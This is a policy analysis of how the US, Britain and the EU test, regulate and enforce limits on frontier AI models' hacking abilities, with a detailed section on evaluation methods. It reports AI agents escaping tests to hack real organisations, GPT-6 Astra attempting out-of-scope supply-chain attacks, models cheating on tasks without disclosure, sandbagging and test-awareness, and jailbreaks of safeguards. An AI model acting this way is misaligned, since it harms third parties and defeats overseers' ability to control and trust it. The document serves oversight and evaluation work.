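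The exclusion might even cover the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which made the bill topical. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face during what OpenAI called an "internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could reply that a test is no longer structured once the model has escaped from it. Congress should settle this by stating that the exclusion ends when a model reaches a system outside the test.

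A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to comply in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would give developers a clearer route to a judge than Anthropic had in June, but its orders would have no expiry date, unlike those in the Frontier Act. The two bills also conflict, since the Frontier Act would let only the commerce secretary restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

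There is a reasonable argument for giving CISA this power. If hospitals or power companies rely on a model, shutting it down could do harm, and CISA is well placed to find out who would be affected. The bill requires the government to consider that risk when it writes the rules. But CISA would have only 90 days to write its first rules, and it has spent more than four years on the CIRCIA rule. It would also need people who understand the models to verify shutdowns through audits, remote data or inspections.

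The new power could also make CISA's existing work harder, because companies may tell the agency less once it can punish them. The bill keeps developers' submissions out of public records, but doesn't stop CISA from using them to impose fines.

### Advising on defenders' readiness

The NSA director must already consult CISA on the threshold for covered models. But CISA knows more about whether a model's likely victims are prepared than about what the model can do, so it is better suited to advising the reviewer on their readiness.

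Much of the necessary information already exists. BOD 26-04 requires civilian agencies to let CISA scan their internet-facing systems and to confirm their list of addresses every quarter. CISA also offers free scans to infrastructure operators. In the compression program example, CISA might report on day 25 that the patch was on 90% of affected agency systems and 60% of the affected water utility systems it could see.

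Those figures would need careful reading, because scans from outside miss equipment that isn't connected to the internet, and the utilities that sign up for them are probably better run than the rest. CISA's regional staff could fill in some of the gaps. The Senate spending proposal would require at least 10 regional offices and a cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory. Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, incident reports would show whether attackers had started using the flaws.

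CISA may always want more time before a release, because its job is defense and some utility will always be running old software. It should therefore have to estimate how many more systems another two weeks would protect, and say what those systems do. If the delay would protect very few more systems, the remaining exposure is a poor reason for it.

Advice is also easy to ignore, and CISA has little influence at the White House. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the Super Intelligence Force, although the Force's work includes critical infrastructure.

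CISA could advise reviewers without a seat on the Force. The president could amend the June order to require CISA to submit a written readiness report before each review ends, and to require the reviewer to respond to it. CISA staff with security clearances would also need the list of flaws found during the review early enough for the agency to start looking for affected systems.

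## How Britain and the European Union divide the work

Britain has a well-funded testing institute that can't stop a release. The European Union has a regulator that can fine developers and take models off the European market, but it is still building its own testing facilities. Neither requires developers to get official permission before launching a model.

### Britain's tester

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 as part of its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute tests developers' models by agreement, often before release. In 2024 it said that it was not a regulator, would not declare any model safe and took no responsibility for a developer's decision to release one.

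AISI publishes results for named models, including how they perform in simulated cyberattacks. It tells the developer more than it tells the public, because a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so companies and foreign governments can set up similar tests, whereas nobody without a clearance can do so with NSA's benchmark.

CAISI has no power over developers either, so AISI's greater influence must have other causes. The most obvious is its funding, which is almost six times CAISI's. AISI is also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer. A warning from AISI can therefore reach the prime minister quickly, while CAISI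 had little say even in the Fable 5 shutdown.

Developers also cite AISI's findings in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Once a company has disclosed a weakness, customers and journalists can ask at the next release whether it is still there. But the company chooses which findings to include, so it may leave out advice it ignored.

AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for all of this. Several developers promised early access at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Politico reported the following April that some still hadn't given it. AISI's access has since improved a great deal, but a developer could legally end it.

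### Britain's defenders and the missing regulator

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ that works with AISI, warns British organizations about threats, advises them on security and helps with serious incidents. The NCSC can't order a company to install a patch, but sector regulators have some power to do so. Rules from 2018 require operators of essential services such as energy and water to manage their cyber risks, and each sector's regulator can fine them up to £17 million. If a model found flaws in software that British water companies use, the NCSC could warn them and the water regulator could press them to act. Most American water utilities have no comparable federal regulator.

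GCHQ also spies on foreign networks, so, like NSA, it must choose between reporting a flaw and keeping it for an operation. It published its procedure for these decisions in 2018. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees them, which gives the defensive side a strong formal position. AISI is outside GCHQ, so a developer can show AISI a model without giving it to an intelligence agency, though a suspicious developer might still wonder how much the two share.

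No law gives any of these bodies a general power to delay a release. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but a government update on AI published on September 7, 2026 listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Britain's existing regulators currently oversee AI, each in its own field, and none is responsible for overseeing a model's ability to hack.

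The committee can't make the government legislate, and a bill that covers everything from hiring software to face recognition could take years. Parliament would also have to decide whether AISI should become part of the new regulator. Keeping AISI separate would help it maintain its frank relationship with developers. The law could let the regulator order a formal test from AISI and receive the results, while keeping AISI's voluntary work confidential.

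### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could do serious harm across the European market. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Frontier Act's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model below that threshold. It can act on an alert from a panel of independent scientists, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Under the Frontier Act, officials would not be able to add models below the threshold.

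American developers have to comply if they offer their models in Europe. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to them wherever they are based. They must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 55* sets out four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
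- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against intruders.

The Act sets no level of hacking ability at which these duties become stricter. A separate Code of Practice adds some detail. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, with comments from hundreds of organizations. Its safety and security chapter lists "cyber offence" among the risks that developers must always assess. This risk includes models that let less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that increase the damage skilled attackers can do, for example by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically.

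The Code has no common pass mark, so two companies could set different limits and both follow it. Each developer defines its own levels of capability, decides how much risk to accept and commits in advance to safeguards for each level. It shouldn't go ahead with a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before release, although this may be an interim version that it completes a few weeks later.

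Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside testers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That requirement is in the Code, though, and Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention outside testers. The Code also makes exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find a qualified tester.

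The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, Tech Policy Press reports. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers hacking, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the duties in Article 55 and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### Harmonised standards

The Code is meant to serve until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission requests such standards from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Their experts draft the standard, the national bodies vote on it, and the Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal.

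A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. Suppose a standard set the number of attempts testers must give a model at each hacking task. A developer that followed it wouldn't have to argue that its testers had tried hard enough, but the regulator could still object to a danger the standard didn't cover. The Code can help a developer show that it complies, but it doesn't create this presumption.

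CEN and CENELEC have so far worked mainly on standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's original 2023 request to them did not include general-purpose models, which apparently still have no harmonised standard. Even the high-risk standards were late, which was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

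The rules for general-purpose models took effect on time because developers could use the Code. An American law could likewise apply quickly written criteria until a slower committee agrees on better ones. But the law should include a common pass mark, or developers will set their own.

### The Commission's powers

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, require access to a model, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

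The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's information isn't enough. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests officials run and train its next model to pass them.

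The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must look at any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous year, and the developer can object to an expert who isn't independent. Under the Frontier Act, the developer would choose its own auditor.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer for stronger safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the article uses the word "request", a developer that refuses can be fined.

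Unlike an approval system such as the FDA's, these powers don't make a developer wait for officials to act before launching. An AI developer in Europe can file its report, launch its model and hear from the AI Office months later, or never. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from cash.ch, reports that Virkkunen said in October that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, but the company doesn't need her agreement to launch it.

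The July regulation includes an emergency power that is closer to a veto. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a violation of the Act. A narrow jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 might not be enough, since a developer can take reasonable precautions and still miss something.

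Before the Commission fines a developer, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings and access to the documents behind them. It can issue an emergency order sooner, and the clause that allows this sets no time limit. The developer could ask the EU's courts to suspend the order. It might also argue that the Commission has exceeded its powers, because emergency orders do not appear in Article 93 and the Commission added them in a regulation on procedure.

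### Testing before release

European officials may also have trouble applying the Act to a model before it goes on sale. The Act's definition leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a second clause excludes them from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out.

The exclusion became important after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations during tests in the summer of 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' argument that the exclusion puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Their reading fits the definition but is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which requires developers to address risks that arise from development. The exclusion shouldn't protect later tests of a model that its developer has already put on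 sale in Europe. A court may have to decide whether it covers tests in which a model escapes before its first release.

If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will usually have a developer's report before launch but no clear right to test the model. Under the June order, NSA can get the model itself, but only if the developer volunteers.

### The first requests for information

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office first used its new powers on August 29. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, and another to more than 30 companies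 about copyright and training data.

Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The 60-member scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models that had escaped control.

All the companies answered the August questions about safety. On November 6 the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes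 didn't know what their agents were doing. She added that the Commission could open investigations, but in late November it was still gathering information.

Ten weeks passed between the two rounds of questions, while the American government took a day to act on the Fable 5 jailbreak. But the Commission was looking into past incidents, and might move faster if it thought an attack was about to happen.

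The AI Office would still need people who can judge the danger. In June about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, Ana Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe reported. In September the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Uuk describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify the companies' claims about computing power and test results. The right to inspect the weights is of little use without that ability.

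### ENISA and repairs

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps national cyber response teams work together, prepares security certification schemes and runs a public database of software flaws. It doesn't regulate AI developers and can't order anyone to install a patch. It also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos.

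The European Union is stricter than the United States with the companies that make software. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to warn national response teams and ENISA within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their products. This requirement applies from September 11, 2026, and from December 2027 makers must also fix flaws without delay.

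The 24-hour rule wouldn't help with the 300 flaws in the compression program described earlier, because only the model under review has found them. The duty to repair would help. The volunteers who maintain the program would mostly be exempt, but a company that sells a product containing it would have to deal with the flaws once it learned of them. Gold Eagle can ask American companies to do the same but can't require it.

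### The three systems compared

| Task | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Treasury, NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark; the NSA director sets the threshold | AISI designs its own tests; no legal threshold | The AI Act sets duties and the Code names the risks; developers decide how much risk is acceptable |
| Testing the model | NSA and CAISI, if the developer volunteers | AISI, if the developer agrees | Developers and the outsiders they hire; the AI Office can demand access |
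| Deciding | The developer, though officials pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | The developer | The developer at launch; the Commission can step in |
| Enforcing the decision | Nobody under the June order; Commerce has used export controls | Nobody | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| Getting the flaws repaired | Gold Eagle coordinates; CISA can direct civilian agencies | The NCSC advises; regulators oversee essential services | ENISA and national teams coordinate; makers must repair their products from December 2027 |

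Britain's experience suggests that a tester can do good work without the power to decide whether a model is released. But CAISI also lacks that power and has been much less influential, so separating testing from enforcement is not enough. A tester also needs money and a government that listens to it.

It is harder to tell whether enforcement powers deter developers from sharing models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 AISI had tested Mythos, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. Anthropic may have preferred a tester that couldn't punish it. But the Commission also couldn't demand access until August, and it hadn't settled who would use a model or how they would secure it. OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked.

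The EU system has the advantage that test results can lead to action. If a model does badly in an AI Office test, the Commission has legal grounds to demand safeguards, whereas AISI can only tell the developer and publish the result. The drawback is that officials who accepted a developer's report before launch may be reluctant to find problems they missed. The scientific panel helps because it can issue an alert without the AI Office's agreement.

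These lessons are hard to apply directly to the United States because most of the developers are American. AISI's criticism of a model rarely hurts a large British company, and AISI might find it harder to publish bad news if OpenAI were based in London. CAISI's reports go to a commerce secretary whose job is to promote the companies CAISI tests.

Washington can also end access to an American model beyond its own borders, as its June letter did for Fable 5 in Europe. London and Brussels can't do this. If the Commission kept an American model off the European market, criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security staff couldn't use it to defend themselves.

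## Measuring offensive cyber capability before release

No single test measures how good a model is at hacking, whether the reviewer is NSA, CAISI, a licensed auditor or Europe's AI Office. Reviewers can test whether a model finds flaws, writes working exploits or carries out a whole intrusion. They can also test how much it helps a human attacker, whether it attacks systems outside its assignment, and how hard its safeguards are to break. A model may look alarming on one of these tests and ordinary on another. Most of the public evidence comes from UK AISI, because in June CAISI stopped publishing its results.

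### Finding flaws and writing exploits

The narrowest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which AI testers borrowed from hacking competitions. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model passes if it retrieves the flag. AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

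No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, it reported average success rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos. That 2.8-point difference is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between AISI's two figures for Mythos, so it is a poor basis for ranking the models.

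These challenges are easy to repeat and score, but they leave out a lot. Mahmoud Ghanem, who worked on AISI's tests, criticized them in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. The setup also reveals that there is a flaw to find, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a program that has no useful one.

Reviewers can instead test the model on real software. If they give it an old version of a program with known flaws, they can count how many it finds, but its training data may have described those flaws. Having the model search current software avoids this problem, but reviewers then can't tell how many flaws it missed, because nobody knows how many there are.

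Writing an exploit is a separate skill from finding a flaw. A model may notice that a program mishandles a file but be unable to use the mistake to take control of the computer, because modern software has several layers of protection. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest cyber risk category partly on the basis of exploit-writing tests. The model broke out of a browser's protections and, separately, combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

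The security company Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had no success against fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Reviewers who use the word should list the protections that were switched on.

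Irregular's perfect score also means these tasks are now too easy. If OpenAI's next model is twice as good at writing exploits, it will also score 100%.

### Task length as a measure of progress

AISI also expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Its staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each narrow task, and they have timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. They then use a model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

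In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of task they can handle, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster one.

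The trend doesn't depend much on any one model. When AISI left out models one at a time, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The long tasks are a bigger weakness. Only six take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not measure the limit of its ability. The trend is useful for deciding when to build harder tests, but a reviewer will learn little about a new model from a time horizon longer than the longest test tasks.

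### A whole simulated intrusion

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to complete an attack with many connected steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. The average distinguishes a model that fails at the last step from one that fails at the second. But it weights every step equally, and one hard step may stop a model that could easily do the next ten.

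A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Only the model version had changed, which gives reviewers a good reason to test the exact version that customers will get, or to repeat some tests when it changes.

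AISI cautioned that neither range had active defenders or the defensive tools common in real companies, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results showed that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but not how it would do against a company whose staff were watching for attacks.

AISI's next range, "Zero Energy", partly addressed this problem. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has separate areas for office work, management and research, and its machines have automated protection. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately planted a way in, so the model had to find one. The model's goal was to gain administrative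 control of the research area.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

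The simulation still had no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC said the result did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

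A security team would have had most of a working day or longer to notice the typical attack. On Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. If that pattern holds elsewhere, test ranges without defenders exaggerate how much more dangerous new models are to well-run companies.

Researchers have begun to add defenders to these tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes ranges in which one AI system defends the network while another attacks it. In some setups, the defender kept the attacker from capturing any flags, though the cost varied widely. A reviewer could run the same attack against no defender, an automated defender and an experienced human team, and report all three results. The human team would be the hardest to standardize because a second agency testing the same model would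 use different people.

### Uplift to human attackers

The tests above let the model work alone. To measure uplift, or how much the model helps people, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give both the same hacking task, and let only one group use the model. They compare how many people in each group finish and how long they take. AISI didn't measure uplift for Zero Energy, and noted that a human steering the model could have improved the results.

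Uplift is closer to what officials want to know, but measured uplift depends heavily on who takes part in the test. A model might save an experienced attacker a few hours and help a beginner succeed sometimes instead of never, so an average over both groups would not accurately describe either.

To find out whether a release gives attackers something new, researchers should let the comparison group use the best model that anyone can already download. A comparison with people who have no AI model shows only how much AI in general has helped attackers. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (AISI).

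These studies are also slow. If 20% of people finish a task without the model, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% with it. It would be difficult to find 160 suitable people who are allowed to use an unreleased model, and give them long enough to attempt a serious intrusion, within the 30 days that the June order allows. Reviewers could save the full study for models that do unusually well on their own and use a smaller one for the rest, as long as they admit that a small study can easily miss a moderate effect.

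As models do more of the work, the difference between uplift and independent attack shrinks. A beginner who can pay $168 for a completed intrusion owes nearly all of that capability to the model. That person would still have to get past the safeguards, gain initial access to the network and avoid being caught, so a good uplift study should include those steps.

### Going beyond the authorized scope

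Companies that hire hackers to test their defenses give them a scope, which is a list of the systems they may attack. After models attacked real organizations during tests in the summer of 2026, AISI built an evaluation to see whether a model would stay within its scope. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation in detail.

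The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a model was partway through a hard hacking challenge and everything it had tried had failed. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the outside world so that nothing real could be harmed. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's misuse filters switched off.

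Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on tests that looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the victim uses. Nobody had asked the models for such an attack, but GPT-6 Astra got as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The rates might have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an earlier stage, such as creating a fake identity.

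In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble, the researchers added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Unclear instructions therefore account for some of the original attacks, but they are less of an excuse for the four that remained.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Earlier models never asked, so a tester who counted only requests for permission would have concluded that Astra was the most careful of the three.

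OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the trend, finding Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Its evaluations included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings could be right. Most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anyone, while AISI chose situations in which the permitted methods had failed. A low average over ordinary work is weak evidence of how a model behaves when permitted methods fail, and AISI's rate can't be used to estimate how often Astra would misbehave in an ordinary week.

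AISI has since used the test on other developers' models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) also examined what models said when asked whether the person they were attacking was real. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications on average than the other models. The test covers only one kind of misconduct, so a model that passes could still exceed its instructions in a way nobody thought to simulate.

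### Resistance to jailbreaks

To test safeguards, reviewers need the product customers will use, with every filter on. They can send it a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it answers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. A fixed set makes models easy to compare, but it only measures resistance to known attacks. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing to prevent old weaknesses from returning, and uses automated attacks to look for new ones.

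AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the British government's DSIT. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

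Hours of expert effort are a reasonable measure of how hard a safeguard is to break, though they depend on who the experts are. AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks in February 2026 (AISI), so the same safeguard might now take less time to break. The first attacker's effort also matters less once the jailbreak is public, because everyone else can copy it.

Percentages can also mislead. After the June shutdown, Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But if a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. A company can make repeated attempts much harder by closing suspicious accounts after a few tries, so reviewers should test the monitoring and account controls together with the filter.

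They should also rerun some of the hacking tasks using a successful jailbreak. A jailbreak that gets one answer out of a model is less serious than one that avoids triggering the filters throughout a 15-hour intrusion.

### Test conditions that change the result

AISI ran Zero Energy with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right way to measure what the model can do, since someone who steals the weights won't keep the safeguards, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. A review needs tests both with and without safeguards, because officials who test only with them on will miss the danger from theft or a new jailbreak.

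The computing budget matters just as much. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and testers limit how many a model may use on each attempt. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates their ability. GPT-5.5 failed one of the six longest tasks under the limit but solved that task on every attempt without the limit. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A reviewer who had stopped each run at 2.5 million would almost certainly have recorded no successes and might have called the model safe.

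It would be sensible to raise the budget until spending more no longer helps, or until the budget exceeds what the attackers in question could spend. Most criminals could spend far more than $168.

Tools also affect the score. A model needs software, called scaffolding, to run commands, keep notes and continue after an error. AISI uses a simple version for its narrow tasks and says better scaffolding would probably raise the results. Internet access helps too. OpenAI explained after the summer's incidents that AISI allowed it in some tests because real attackers can download tools. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which was safer but slightly less realistic.

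A model can also appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting the task or its environment, according to AISI. AISI found that every model it checked for such cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably disclose it when asked. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a result. Forkast reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Neither scoring rule is quite right, because a real attacker doesn't care whether a route was intended, but a trick that works only on the test's scoring program is useless against a bank. Someone has to read the records of the runs and decide which kind of shortcut the model took.

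### Models that recognize a test

A model that detects it is being tested may be more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave the lack of real harm as its reason for attacking targets outside its scope. Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to its high rate of such attacks, but they couldn't say how much.

They doubted that the stated reason was always the real one. Astra noticed some mistakes in the simulation, but it also invented others. In one run, it called a 64-character code fake because it supposedly had only 63 characters. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. The instructions applied whether or not the target was real.

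The main worry with capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers told it to evade monitoring. Nobody has shown that it does so without such an instruction, but reviewers who saw only the score would have trouble telling if it did.

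Reviewers can check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, by looking for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones that need the same skills. They can also compare the final model with earlier versions, and read its reasoning if the developer gives them access. A high score is still more trustworthy than a low one, because a model can fail on purpose but can't fake a working attack unless it cheats. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and none would make low scores equally trustworthy.

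### How many attempts are enough

Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which is the 95% confidence interval. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. The same method, called Clopper-Pearson, gives these ranges for AISI's results.

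| Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

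The first two ranges overlap substantially. If both versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes in total, their scores would still differ by three or more about 37% of the time by chance. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but the scores of 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 aren't enough to prove it on their own.

It takes many more runs to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. A model with a 5% success rate has a 0.95^*n* chance of failing *n* attempts in a row, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. A reviewer therefore needs 59 attempts without a success to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 5%. After ten failures, the reviewer can say only that the rate is probably below 26%.

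One genuine success, by contrast, shows that the model can do the task. The number of runs needed therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. A few may be enough if officials must show that a model is dangerous, but if the developer must show that it isn't, someone has to pay for dozens.

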